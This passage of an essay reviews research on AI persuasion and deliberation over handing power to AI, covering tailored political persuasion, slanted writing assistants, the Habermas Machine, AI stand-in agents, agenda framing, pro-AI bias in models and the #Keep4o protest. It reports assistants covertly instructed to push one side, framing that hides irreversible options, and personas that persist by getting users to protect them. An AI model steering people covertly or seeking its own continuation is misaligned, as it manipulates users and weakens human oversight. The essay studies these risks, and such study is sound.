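The tactics that depend most on listening also did poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to draw out the listener's views before arguing, or to appeal to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Argyle and colleagues got their weakest results from motivational interviewing, in which GPT-4 asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves. These results are some evidence against a large benefit from learning about the listener during the conversation. They aren't conclusive, because a persuader told to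 listen has less time to argue in a short conversation.

Outside politics the results are more mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people considered a fictional scenario on which they had no prior opinions, and the untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Many people may also have few settled opinions on whether AI should succeed humanity.

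### Changing minds and getting people to act

All these comparisons of tailored with untailored political messages measured what people said they thought. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such measures. In its experiments, AI models talked with 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

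The tactics that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate link is still possible (a correlation of 0.05 from 15 points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55). But arguing from information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised them by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

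Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign for succession that knew which group someone belonged to could therefore give facts to the doubtful and plans to the sympathetic. No experiment here compared that approach with treating everyone alike, so personal data may be more useful for producing votes than the 0.43 points suggests. However, signing a petition takes little effort, so like the donations to Save the Children, it is weak evidence about succession.

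### Reasons that everyone can answer

On current evidence, tailoring adds little to the persuasive effect of a single political conversation. It could still damage a deliberation, because if each deliberator hears different arguments in private, nobody can publicly answer all of them.

The principle at stake is that reasons for a decision that binds everyone should be public, so that anyone the decision binds can hear them and reply. One purpose of this is to catch mistakes. Suppose an AI persuader has 40 arguments for succession and talks privately with 1,000 deliberators, giving each person three arguments. Each argument reaches 75 people on average. Suppose also that one argument contains a subtle error about consciousness that only one person in 200 would spot. If the AI put this argument to the whole group, the chance that somebody would spot the error is over 99%. If it reaches 75 people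 picked at random, the chance is

1 − 0.995⁷⁵ ≈ 0.31.

Tailoring makes this worse. A system that gives each person whatever is likely to persuade them will tend to keep a bad argument away from those who would see through it, even if nobody has asked it to hide anything. Someone who does notice the error may not know that 74 other people heard the same argument, so they may not bother to mention it.

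I think the principle can't sensibly cover every remark, and it matters most for a speaker who reaches a large share of the people deliberating. People have always argued in private. Canvassers adapt to whoever opens the door and friends talk politics over dinner, yet nobody concludes that this makes elections worthless. Private arguments between humans come from many people who disagree with one another, so a listener who hears a bad argument may well hear the reply later. A single AI system holding a thousand private conversations is more like one speaker, and no listener hears everything it says.

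### The teacher and the advocate

Adapting to a listener can't be wrong in itself, or teaching would be wrong. Shiller argues that artificial lives could make better use of the land and energy that human lives need. A teacher explaining this argument might talk about fields to a farmer and budgets to an accountant. Both students learn the same argument, including its weak points, so if the farmer finds a flaw, the accountant can use the objection too, and the teacher would lose nothing if each heard the other's lesson.

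An advocate might tell each voter only what that voter wants to hear. She might assure a religious voter that AI systems will leave the churches alone, and a voter who dislikes the churches that AI systems will end their influence. She can't keep both promises, but if the conversations are private, the voters are unlikely to compare what she told them and find out.

A more careful advocate is harder to expose. He says nothing false and never contradicts himself. He tells a patient about cures, a taxpayer about savings and a conservationist about recovering forests, but he never mentions that the choice may be irreversible, because nobody wants to hear it. Publishing all his conversations wouldn't reveal a lie, and it might even help him, because each voter would learn about the other benefits. But it would also let an opponent read the whole case and point out what is missing, which is impossible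 while the conversations stay private.

An experiment on financial advice suggests that people talking with an AI can find it hard to tell whether it is teaching them or advocating a position. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparably good pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own choice. For half of the participants, it tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic data and values, while the recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same.

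Among people who got the fitted arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about twice as high. They said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, more trustworthy or better on any other measure. The AI adapted its explanation much as the teacher does, giving everyone the same evidence, but it argued for a set conclusion and steered people towards a ranking that there was no special reason to consider right.

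This is one small experiment, and a person's circumstances are a proper reason to prefer one investment over another. As in the stock task, people may reasonably weigh the considerations about succession differently, so changes of emphasis could matter more for succession than for the policy questions where tailoring had little effect. If they do, making reasons public would help less than the example of the two voters suggests, because anyone reading the transcripts would find the same evidence in all of them.

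### Years of acquaintance

The political experiments described so far tested persuaders who had just met their listeners. But someone deciding about succession might consult an assistant they had used daily for ten years and that remembered every conversation. Results from tailoring arguments to six demographic facts are a poor guide to what such an assistant could do. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that repeated contact, or background information that is harder to obtain, might succeed where their tailoring failed.

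The nearest evidence is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study in which 992 people talked daily with a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, a profile from a long questionnaire for others, and neither for the rest. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent. The increase was about the same in all three groups, so familiarity had more effect than memory. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Exploratory analyses found a few signs that memory mattered, including that people disclosed more personal information to the chatbot that remembered them.

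Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot gave advice and had no position to argue for, so the study can't show whether familiarity makes people easier to persuade. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a dataset in which people discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to persuade people over much longer relationships. It draws on conversations spread over years and tracks how receptive a person currently is, which strategies have worked on them and how they negotiate.

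Even large amounts of personal data may add little to persuasion, and the small gains in short experiments may stay small. But a long acquaintance also builds trust, which none of the experiments on tailored political messages varied. A trusted friend or family doctor might be as persuasive as an unfamiliar AI, but after ten years the AI might be the trusted one. A long reflection lasting centuries would make such lifelong relationships normal, and arguments made within them would be especially hard to answer in public. Other people could read the transcript, but much of what made the argument convincing would come from years of earlier conversations.

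## Drafting the texts and framing the question

An assistant that someone has used for ten years can also influence their decisions without arguing for anything. It might write the briefing they read before a meeting, list the options, summarize what other people said and suggest how to end their next sentence. Persuasion changes people's minds, agenda-setting changes which topics they think about, and framing is the choice of the question, options and wording presented to them.

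Suppose an AI writes a briefing on succession with ten pages on economic growth and half a page on whether anyone could reverse the change. Every sentence could be true, and the briefing could make no recommendation. A reader could finish it with her opinion unchanged, then spend the afternoon discussing growth because the briefing focused on it. An experimenter would find no persuasive effect, because that measure compares people's answers to a fixed statement and misses the influence of whoever chose the statement.

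In practice agenda-setting often changes opinions too, and researchers who study writing assistants have measured by how much.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour one side and did not tell the participants.

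People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting its suggestions. The assistant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on the task, though less than it influenced those who hurried.

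Participants' own views also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted views by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, each shift is about five points, not far below the 6.9 that professional canvassers achieved by arguing. The comparison is rough because Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected few entrenched views, and they asked for those views only once, minutes after the writing.

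Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose assistant shared their opinion denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. On succession, the people most likely to object to a slanted assistant may therefore be those whose views it opposes, and others could easily dismiss their complaints as partisan.

To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, analysed logs from 1,291 of the original sessions in *Reactive Writers* and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions to them. Suggestions appeared after every pause, and the interviewees mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than first working out what they thought, as writers normally do. One had planned to write about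 the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Some people who rejected a suggestion still used their essay to argue against the point it had raised.

The logs fit this account. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% faster, presumably because they spent so long reading suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. Bhat and colleagues also found that the more suggestions someone saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it. That correlation is weaker evidence, because the assistant was continuing the writer's own text and would suggest more about bullying to someone already writing about it.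 The differences between the groups don't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

People can easily agree with suggestions that leave out what they consider most important. A deliberator writing about succession might agree with everything her assistant suggests about cures and scientific discovery. She might also agree that irreversibility matters more than either, but never write about it because it didn't come up.

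GPT-3 is far behind current models, and the researchers made it much more one-sided than any ordinary product would be. These experiments can't show whether a newer assistant would have more influence because it writes better, or less because nobody has told it to take a side.

### What readers make of AI-drafted opinions

In a large public deliberation, members mostly learn what others think by reading what they wrote. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23% of the time.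 In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

Other people then rated both versions without knowing which was which. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. They also seemed less angry and more educated. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph. All three models shifted readers' impressions in much the same directions.

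In the debate over succession, the change in how confident writers seem may do the most harm. AI made writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure seem 18.3 points more confident, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6 points. Doubt about whether AI systems are conscious is one of the main reasons for caution, and an assembly reading AI-drafted submissions would see less doubt than the public has.

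The submissions would also resemble one another. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe correlation neglect, in which people treat sources with a common origin as if they were independent. Three hundred submissions that make the same point may seem to come from three hundred people who thought of it separately. If they all used the same assistant, some of the agreement could come from the assistant.

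Warning writers about AI distortion doesn't seem to help. Röttger and colleagues had some writers twice acknowledge a notice that AI tends to distort writing in specific ways, such as making opinions look more extreme. These writers edited no more than the others and preferred the AI version about as often. Training a system to pick drafts closer to the writer's position reduced the exaggeration, but writers were then less willing to accept the drafts.

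Röttger and colleagues measured how readers perceived writers, so their results can't show whether the writers' own views changed. They might have, since Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they write. A deliberator who signs a paragraph that expresses more confidence than she has could become more confident, though nobody has tested this with current assistants.

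### A machine that drafts common ground

AI can also write on behalf of a group. A team at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, to help people who disagree find a statement they can all accept. In the main experiments, groups of up to five people spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

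Each member first writes a short opinion. One language model drafts a set of candidate statements for the group, for example 32. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The system then combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time, and returns the winner. In the experiments, the members ranked several statements produced this way and wrote criticisms of the top-ranked one. The system then drafted new statements in response, and the members voted again.

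*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which covers 5,734 people, reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them more informative, clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The mediators were people playing that role for the experiment, so a professional might have done better. They took several minutes to write each statement, while the machine took seconds.

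In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask whether such a mediator can be fair at each stage of the simulated election. The counting is the easiest stage to inspect because it follows a known rule, which the organisers can change to give minorities more weight. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share.

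The predictions are harder to check, and language models may predict less accurately for people who don't write in standard English. Suppose three members of a group of five prefer statement A and two prefer B, and the model predicts each member's preference correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will then pick B about 13% of the time. If its accuracy for the three who prefer A is only 80%, it will pick B about 45% of the time. The members still vote on the statements the machine returns, but a statement that loses the simulated election may never reach them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct them.

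Even a fair count of accurate predictions would not help if the candidates were all alike, and the original team did nothing to vary them beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all 32 describe some kind of careful handover to AI, the winning one will too.

Checking is much harder with large groups. Five people can compare a statement with their five opinions, but nobody will compare one with a thousand opinions, and the machine might include views that no one expressed. Tessler and colleagues propose splitting a thousand people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. However, a view held by one person at each table, or a hundred people in all, might drop out entirely in the first round.

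### Agreement without a conversation

Members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that although people may be franker when nobody is judging them, they have little chance to build trust or empathy. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a related criticism, arguing that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

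Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects to the way the team measured success, because people can rank a statement highly without having reasoned together about it. In Flechtner's view, good deliberation produces a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the choice, even among people who still disagree about what to choose. Political scientists measure this with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies, and for each pair of participants the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are.

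For example, suppose two people's ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.6 and their policy rankings a correlation of 0.2. The gap is 0.4. The index is one minus twice the average gap, so for this pair it is

1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

If they talk and their policy rankings come to correlate at 0.5, the gap falls to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. They may still want different policies, but their disagreement over policy now more closely matches their disagreement over the considerations. Flechtner claims only that the Habermas Machine's rankings can't be used to determine whether it would pass this test, not that it fails.

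The objection seems right about what the rankings prove, though it may understate what participants did. They read a statement built from one another's opinions, criticised it and often changed their minds, so they had some contact with other people's reasons, even if a machine filtered them. On succession, the filter could hide a lot of disagreement. Everyone might approve the statement "Any transfer of power to AI should be careful and reversible". A supporter could read it as permission to begin, while an opponent could read it as a ban because she thinks no such transfer could be reversed. The group would agree on the statement but learn almost nothing about how its members disagree.

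### AI stand-ins for the public

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) make a more radical proposal in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They suggest that AI take people's place in discussions of AI policy, where many questions are technical and few people have time to study them. An AI agent interviews someone and then argues on that person's behalf with other people's agents, while another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts and revises the resulting policy.

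The researchers tried this with 746 Americans, who had to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three processes and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.6 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them, and 6.1 for being interviewed by a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, but they generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and they rated speaking for themselves and using an agent about equally fair. In every discussion, though, the other members were AI agents playing invented people.

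A person's influence may depend on how their agent behaves. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. Some people could therefore have more influence than others with the same vote because they subscribed to a different AI service.

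The agents may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues first asked agents representing simulated people to write a policy freely, every discussion ended at the earliest round the system allowed, because the agents already agreed. Flechtner found something similar in 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful and well reasoned as human deliberators, but they started with about a third of the humans' diversity of opinion and gained about a third as much on the Deliberative Reason Index. Giving agents personas based on real assembly members' answers made them more diverse than the humans, but in a small pilot it didn't improve the index. This evidence counts more against stand-ins than against the Habermas Machine, where humans still supply the opinions.

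When an agent speaks for a person, it is hard to say whose views it expresses. The person answers interview questions, but an AI chose those questions and so strongly influenced which of the person's views came up. The agent then decides what to argue and when to compromise, and the Policy Writer chooses the final words. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the person isn't there to change their mind on hearing a good argument. They also suggest that agents could consider confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. The people bound by the decision would then be unable to check the reasons for it or respond to them.

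Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it, which seems reasonable for a budget. The arrangement is much stranger for succession, because AI systems would be debating on humanity's behalf whether AI systems should take over. If models lean towards options that involve AI, every agent in the debate would lean the same way. Leaving the debate to AI systems would also give them part of the power being debated.

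### One assembly, two questions

In a hypothetical assembly of 100 people, 60 oppose any AI succession and 40 support it. If the organisers ask "Should AI succeed humanity?", the members vote 60 to 40 against.

Suppose the organisers had asked an AI to prepare the agenda, and it had proposed the question "On what terms should the handover happen?" This could be an honest mistake, since the question would seem sensible to someone convinced by Sutton's argument that succession will happen anyway. But it treats Sutton's conclusion as settled, so nobody has to defend his four steps. It also assumes that there would be a single handover with terms, and that the AI systems would keep to those terms once humans could no longer enforce them.

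The AI offers three options: a handover over a hundred years, with a human right to halt it; a handover within twenty years, with guaranteed land and income for humans; and a handover as soon as experts judge AI systems to be conscious. Of the 60 opponents, 55 choose the slowest option as the least bad and five abstain. Ten of the supporters also choose it, 18 choose the twenty-year plan and 12 choose the handover that depends on the experts. The hundred-year handover wins with 65 of the 95 votes cast, or 68%. Succession therefore gets a two-thirds majority in an assembly where most people oppose it, and a supermajority rule like the one Ord suggests for irreversible choices wouldn't have stopped it.

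Nobody has changed their mind about succession, so the persuasive effect is zero, and nobody has been silenced. If every member speaks for six minutes, opponents have 360 of the 600 minutes. They can use that time to oppose any handover, which does nothing to decide among the three options, or to argue for the slowest option and help it win. An equal right to speak gives them an equal chance to influence the answer, but the question excludes the answer they want.

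Members could refuse the question, and some probably would. But the 40 supporters have little reason to see anything wrong with it, and the opponents may worry that walking out would leave the choice to people who want a faster handover. Asking about terms is also proper once people have agreed to a handover. The first question isn't neutral either, since many people will picture human extinction when they hear "succeed humanity" and may reject forms of shared power they would otherwise have accepted.

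Adding "no handover" to the list would fix most of the problem, but the number of options also matters. Suppose a later ballot has one handover option, which all 40 supporters choose, and three refusals: "never", "not this century" and "ask again in fifty years". If the 60 opponents split 25, 20 and 15 among the refusals, the handover wins with 40 votes. A rule that compares options two at a time, like the one in the Habermas Machine, would prevent this because all 60 opponents prefer each refusal to the handover, but no counting rule can make up for an option missing from the list.

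## When AI itself is the subject of the persuasion

An AI that lists the options for an assembly on succession is writing about AI. The experiments described so far hardly cover that situation, because they dealt mostly with ordinary politics, charity and social media. No published experiment appears to have had a model argue for or against succession and then measured people's views. The closest one tested whether a model could make people care more about digital minds, meaning existing or hypothetical minds that run on computer hardware.

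### Arguing for digital humans

In this online experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine digital humans, complete simulations of people's bodies and brains. The description said that digital humans would be able to suffer exactly as biological humans do. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how bad it would be to harm a digital human compared with harming a typical human, and how capable of suffering they thought a digital human would be. They answered the same questions about chimpanzees. Each participant then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o. For some participants, it argued that harming a digital human would be just as wrong as harming a typical human, and for the others it made the same argument about chimpanzees. Afterwards, participants saw their first answers again and could change them.

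These are the average ratings of the being that participants had discussed:

| Rating (0–100) | Before | After | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong of harming a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| Digital human's capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| Wrong of harming a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzee's capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |

The effect sizes compare the change in ratings in the group that discussed a being with the change in the same ratings in the other group. They aren't comparable with the standardised leads quoted earlier for AI over human persuaders. The 12.5-point rise for digital humans is about 0.35 standard deviations of people's initial ratings (SD = 36.1).

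People had read that digital humans suffer just as we do, yet they rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 53.7, so many of them evidently didn't believe it. That doubt seems to explain much of their low concern. Across the whole sample, people who rated the capacity to suffer ten points higher rated the wrongness of harming digital humans 6.5 points higher on average. GPT-4o raised the capacity rating by ten points, so if the link is causal, about half of its effect on the harm rating came from making people less sceptical that a simulation could suffer.

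The researchers think much of the shift may come from participants trying to please them. The aim of the conversation was obvious, and participants saw their old answers right afterwards, which strongly hinted at what was expected. Using the other group as a control removes any general tendency to raise ratings, but not the wish to please the researchers when rating the particular being just discussed. The researchers planned to question the same people again about a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

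They also warn that the effect may be larger for digital humans because ratings of harm to chimpanzees had less room to rise. Those ratings started at 83.9 and rose 3.7 points, which is 23% of the 16.1 points available. Ratings for digital humans rose 12.5 points, which is 22% of the 55.6 available. On this measure the conversations worked about equally well, so the results give little reason to think that views about digital minds are unusually easy to change.

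Shiller and Faggella both rely on moral concern for digital minds in their arguments for succession. Shiller assumes that artificial minds could matter as much as ours, and Faggella wants AI to carry consciousness further. Someone convinced by GPT-4o would have lost one reason for rejecting their arguments, but she wouldn't have to accept succession. Most people think it very wrong to harm their neighbours but don't want to give them their homes. Digital humans are also copies of us, so concern for them might not extend to AI systems that aren't modelled on human brains.

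### Which way models lean

GPT-4o argued for digital humans because researchers told it to, but there is some evidence that current models lean towards AI even without such an instruction. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. This may be good advice rather than a sign of bias, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

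The researchers therefore turned to US salary records, where they could check the models' answers. The models overestimated the pay of AI jobs by 11.0% and that of closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. In the cleanest test, the researchers took 495 pairs of jobs and swapped only the titles, keeping the occupation, location, industry and year the same. An AI-related title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The real AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.7% more than their partners, so the models exaggerated the premium:

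1.102 ÷ 1.027 ≈ 1.073,

or about 7% too much. This might reflect enthusiasm for technology in general, so the researchers also compared AI degree programmes with neighbouring computing programmes. The models overestimated the number of qualifications awarded by about 28% more for AI, and every model leaned the same way in both tests.

An assembly would be asking about power, and it would have no salary records to check the answers against. But an AI that includes AI in three out of four lists might do the same when a ministry asks it how to run hospitals or courts, and each answer could move a society slightly towards a gradual handover. Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a survey in which language models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. Of the findings on models' leanings, this one is the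 most relevant to succession.

Models also favour text written by models, whatever it is about. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, using one description written by a human and one written by a model. Models chose the product described by GPT-4 in 89% of cases, compared with 36% for human judges. The figures were 78% and 61% for papers, and 70% and 58% for films. There were only 13 human judges. When the older GPT-3.5 had written the text, the gaps were mostly smaller, and there was no gap for films.

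This could tilt a debate even if no model is biased for or against succession. Suppose that supporters have AI draft their submissions, while opponents, who are warier of AI, write their own. An organiser then asks a model to pick the better submission from each of 100 pairs, one from each side and equally good. If the model preferred AI-written submissions as often as it did AI-written papers, it would shortlist 78 from supporters and 22 from opponents. Human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, but less often, and at their rate would shortlist 61 and 39.

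Asking another company's model to check the shortlist probably wouldn't help much. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the models shared a preference for model-written text, with no clear extra preference for their own. The estimated premium for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points. The order of the two texts often mattered more than their content, and in a typical run it settled about 40% of the choices.

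The direction of a model's bias can depend on how someone asks the question. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from recommending music to piloting a plane. Every model rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. Ratings for the algorithm fell further when the researchers described it as a language-model agent, and so as something like the models themselves.

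The researchers then showed the same models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human had the better record in half of the trials. An unbiased model would therefore have bet on the algorithm half of the time. When the task was predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time, and many chose it even when the human had the far better record.

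In January 2026 the researchers repeated the work with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. The newer models bet much more sensibly and leaned only slightly towards the algorithm. Their stated trust in the algorithm and the human had become nearly equal, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than the older models had. So in 2024 a model's own answer about whether it favoured AI would have been misleading, and the results of testing its bets that year would have been out of date by 2026.

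Some influences may push models away from succession, and others may push them towards it. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that AI companies have strong incentives to train models to deny being conscious, whether or not the denial is true. A deliberator who asked such a model about Faggella's argument might hear the company's policy presented as a finding about machine minds. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that models preferred saving one human to saving several animals, but that this preference disappeared when the humans and animals had equal cognitive capacity. A model that weighed lives by cognitive capacity might favour AI systems that think better than we do, though the study covered only humans and animals.

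None of these results shows that a model wants AI succession. Training on text that is enthusiastic about AI could lead a model to inflate salary estimates even if it has no wishes, and Bo and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that models hold preferences. Philosophers dispute whether an AI has interests of its own, but slanted advice would affect deliberators the same way whether or not it does.

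### Why successionist ideas might spread

A tilt could also come from people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that they are under pressure to find successionism attractive. Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague and one of Laurito's co-authors, believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly asks why it would spread whether or not it were true.

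Kulveit starts with the strain on people who build AI. Most of them know the argument that humans might not stay in control of much more powerful minds, but they build AI anyway and want to think of themselves as good. Other strains affect more people, such as sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and the conflict between talk of catastrophe and the general belief that technology makes life better. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve these strains to catch on, and successionism relieves them very well. If AI systems are humanity's children and deserve to inherit, then the people building them are doing something noble and nobody needs to grieve.

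Successionists can build their case mostly from existing ideas. Kulveit points to stories about human cruelty, the long campaign to widen moral concern beyond one's own race and species, and claims about the inevitable direction of history. He cites Moravec's "mind children" and a similar remark by Sutton about raising AI as we raise children. He also thinks successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but then rely on the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good.

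The account fits some facts. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest close to AI development, and people from three leading AI companies attended the "Worthy Successor" symposium. But people who already like the idea of AI succession may be more likely to work in AI. Moravec was also writing about worthy successors in 1993, when few people in the field had reason to feel guilty about imminent superintelligence. The pressure may therefore help explain why the idea is spreading now, but not where it came from.

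In the comments on Kulveit's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He says someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, and calls Kulveit's a new weapon in a contest between two camps. Kulveit replies that he has similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom, and accepts that he should have used several examples.

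Another commenter objects that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring, while ignoring the reasoning behind them, would undermine nearly everything anyone believes. On one view of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Kulveit answers that many ideas spread because they are useful, like the rule of stopping at a red light. He thinks successionism needs a different explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events or coordinate. He adds that ethics is hard enough for people to find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the versions he discusses. The last point needs some qualification because Shiller, a philosopher, has defended replacement in print, though one philosopher doesn't make the view common.

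Some commenters who favour a union of humans and AI argue about the substance instead. They say human improvement is far too slow to be an alternative, and that if humanity is likely to destroy itself anyway, building powerful AI at least leaves some intelligence alive. Another says the story about spreading ideas does not settle whether humans or AI systems would be better stewards of what matters.

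I think that last reply is right that Kulveit's argument is a reason not to treat the growing popularity of successionism as evidence for it, but doesn't make successionism less likely to be true. Rejecting succession is comforting too, since most of us would like to believe that our own kind deserves to last.

### AI personas and the campaign for GPT-4o

Kulveit thinks AI systems can now help spread such ideas. A persona, meaning a character that a model plays consistently, can repeat a belief to many people and persuade some of them to pass it on. He describes two opposing pressures. Without moderation, the personas that last are those that get people to look after them by claiming to be conscious, forming bonds and appearing to need protection. But companies want assistants that seem harmless and content, and often instruct them to deny consciousness. He expects personas to spread softer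 themes, such as partnership between humans and AI or the moral claims of AI, more often than outright replacement, but is unsure of the overall effect.

*How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) provides a little evidence about what AI agents discuss among themselves. It covers 357 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Other agents responded well to posts in which agents reflected on their own consciousness and nature, and gave less attention to posts about human culture. The humans who run these agents can set their personalities, so we can't tell how much of this pattern came from the models. Popularity among agents also doesn't show that a theme would persuade people.

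The better evidence comes from people who campaigned to keep a model. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described practical dependence, for example in creative work. Lai also found that being denied a choice turned private complaints into a public protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how most users felt. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes similar attachment in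 another language, quoting a Japanese user who cried all morning over losing a friend. It also quotes English-speaking users who simply thought the new model reasoned badly.

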